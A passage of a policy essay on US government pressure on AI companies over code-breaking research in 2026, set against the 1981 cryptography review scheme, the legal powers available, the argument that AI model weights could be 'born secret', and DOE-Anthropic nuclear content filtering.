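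Companies may have been under more pressure than the word "request" suggests. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he does not name, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, a company had good reason to agree to a pause, because the government could delay its next product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

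### What a pause costs

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months, and that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. On those figures, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead, although a general lead in AI is not necessarily a lead in code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research themselves.

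A two-month pause could still help the people who have to replace the weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems off it in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will presumably take longer. The pause helps if it delays a working attack by more than it delays the repairs. But the people making the repairs also need the researchers' findings, partly to know which systems to repair first.

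Few experts who know the details speak publicly. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Others had to guess from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on a common type of encryption based on elliptic curves. Energy Department reviewers had given away similar clues when they told Kenneth Ford which passages of his memoir to cut. The NSA had less choice, because it could hardly tell people to replace an algorithm without naming it.

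### The voluntary scheme of 1981

The NSA had a similar dispute with universities in the late 1970s, when academics began to publish strong encryption methods. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The office withdrew both orders within months, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with researchers, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members came mostly from universities and scientific societies, and the NSA's general counsel took part.

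In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review:

1. The NSA would announce which kinds of cryptography paper it wanted to see, and keep the definition narrow.
2. Authors would send it such papers before publication.
3. The NSA would reply promptly, and explain any cut or delay it wanted as far as secrecy allowed.
4. If the author disagreed, a committee of five would give an opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members. The president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
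5. The author could then publish anyway.

Davida, a member, dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did harm, and that restraints would weaken data protection for businesses and citizens. He thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of other researchers. The majority could answer that authors lost little by asking for an opinion they were free to ignore.

Some authors sent in their papers, and the NSA asked for few changes. Others never took part, and the scheme faded as the field grew and spread abroad. A case in 1989 showed that an employer may be less independent of the government than a professor. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. Someone then gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

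The 2026 requests resemble the Xerox case more than the 1981 scheme, in which the study group published its terms, dealt only with finished papers and let the author make the final decision. In 2026 the NSA approached the AI companies privately and asked them to stop the research itself, and the researchers were bound by whatever their employers accepted.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because flaws in widely used encryption help it read foreign messages. Soghoian argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws leans towards secrecy, and that it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If the NSA sees AI companies' findings first, a committee with a majority of outsiders, like the one proposed in 1981, would be a useful check on what it does with them.

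### What the law can reach

The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons data no matter who produces it. Congress does not appear to have passed an equivalent law for research on cryptography, biology or AI, so officials who want to stop a private company from publishing such work have to use laws written for other purposes.

| Power | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted Data, from any source | Every other subject |
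| Executive Order 13526 | Information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls | A company's own discovery, made with its own money |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | An invention in a patent application, even without government funding | Work that nobody tries to patent |
| Export rules | Controlled technology that a company sends abroad or shows to foreign staff | Most published research |
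| Contracts and secrecy agreements | Whoever signed | Competitors and foreign laboratories |

Patent secrecy orders come closest to the born-secret doctrine, since they can bar inventors who have never worked for the government from disclosing their inventions. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation for an order, and violating one can lead to up to two years in prison. An AI company can avoid the law by not applying for a patent. American patents also do not cover mathematical methods as such, so a new attack on a cipher is likely to fall outside the law.

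Export rules could seriously disrupt an AI company's work, because these companies employ many foreign researchers and may need a licence to show them a controlled code-breaking method. But the controls generally stop applying to technology once a company publishes it, so the rules are strictest for results it keeps to itself. In the 1990s, officials also tried to control publication by requiring a licence to post encryption source code. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued, and federal judges found that the requirement violated the First Amendment. The government relaxed its rules before the case reached a final ruling.

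Contracts are most effective at holding back results when the government is paying for the research. Anthropic, for example, made a $200 million deal with the Department of Defense to develop specialised models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Such a contract can impose secrecy on the work it pays for, but does not automatically cover the company's other research. A clearance binds the person who holds it, which may be why the NSA is considering requiring clearances. A researcher who signed the necessary agreement would be in Ford's position, not that of Howard Morland, who had signed nothing.

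The reported request for a small team that coordinates with the NSA could also change what the government can classify. The government does not control a discovery that a company makes alone, but if the NSA directs the team or gives it secret information, officials would have a better argument for classifying the results. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. That could happen under such an arrangement, but the executive order seems less likely to allow it for work a company did independently.

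There also seems to be no general law that would let the NSA see AI results first. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Could an AI model be born secret?

The position may be different when a model produces nuclear information. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act could apply both to what a model writes and to its weights. They start from the *Progressive* case, in which the government objected to Morland's combination of public facts. A chatbot can also combine public facts into a weapon design, and they think its developer may then have communicated Restricted Data, even if nobody involved had seen a secret document.

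This follows from the text of the Act, but the case is a weak precedent because it ended before an appeals court could rule on the born-secret doctrine. DOE's regulation is another obstacle because it requires the department to announce publicly whenever it classifies private work as Restricted Data. An announcement soon after a model's release would suggest to everyone with a copy that the model contained information worth extracting.

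Zhang and Henderson distinguish models whose weights anyone can download from those that a company runs on its own computers. They suggest that downloadable weights might be born secret if users can extract nuclear secrets from them, but that perhaps only the outputs would be secret if the company can filter the answers. This distinction is a sensible guide to danger, because a company can still repair a faulty filter after release, when downloaded weights are beyond its control. It is less convincing as a reading of the Act, which defines Restricted Data by subject, not by how easily someone can get it. A weapon design is still classified when it is in a locked safe. By the same logic, the weights of a filtered model would be classified, and most of the company's engineers could not legally work on them.

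It would be hard to treat only the weights that hold nuclear information as secret, because models spread what they learn across very large numbers of weights. A classification officer might have to treat the whole model as secret or none of it.

Proving intent is also a problem for prosecutors. To convict someone of communicating Restricted Data, they must prove an intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or "reason to believe" the data will be used to do so. An AI developer normally intends neither and does not see an answer before the user does. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in the *Progressive* case inferred reason to believe from the danger of the information itself. They add that AI companies have given prosecutors more evidence by warning publicly about nuclear risks. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to such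 risks than a year before.

A general warning that future models may be dangerous is poor evidence that a developer expected a particular answer to help an enemy. The argument would be stronger against a company that released a model after its own tests had produced a plausible design. But using test results this way would discourage testing, since a company that never tested its models would know less and be harder to convict. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance for developers, which would reduce this problem by telling companies what to test for and whom to ask. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

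For the encryption findings, the Act is no help to the government, however broadly a court reads it. They are not nuclear data.

### Screening nuclear questions

DOE has worked with AI companies on nuclear content without settling these legal questions. In November 2024 the government set up a task force that included DOE and its laboratories to test AI models for national security risks. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter, built with the NNSA and the laboratories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as reactors or medicine. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests, had begun using the filter on conversations with Claude, and offered to share the approach with other companies.

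A company without cleared staff cannot read the classification guides, so it cannot check a model's answers against them. The NNSA instead gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers could use. The list is less precise than a guide, but a filter that looks for suspicious subjects and purposes reveals much less than one that blocks only correct statements about weapons. A user could submit statements to the latter and learn from the refusals which guesses were right. DOE's no-comment policy is meant to prevent this kind of confirmation.

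Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Doing this without blocking legitimate work will probably be harder than it is for weapon designs, which few people outside government have a good reason to request. Cryptographers routinely try to break the systems they study, and the companies call this best practice in their statement.
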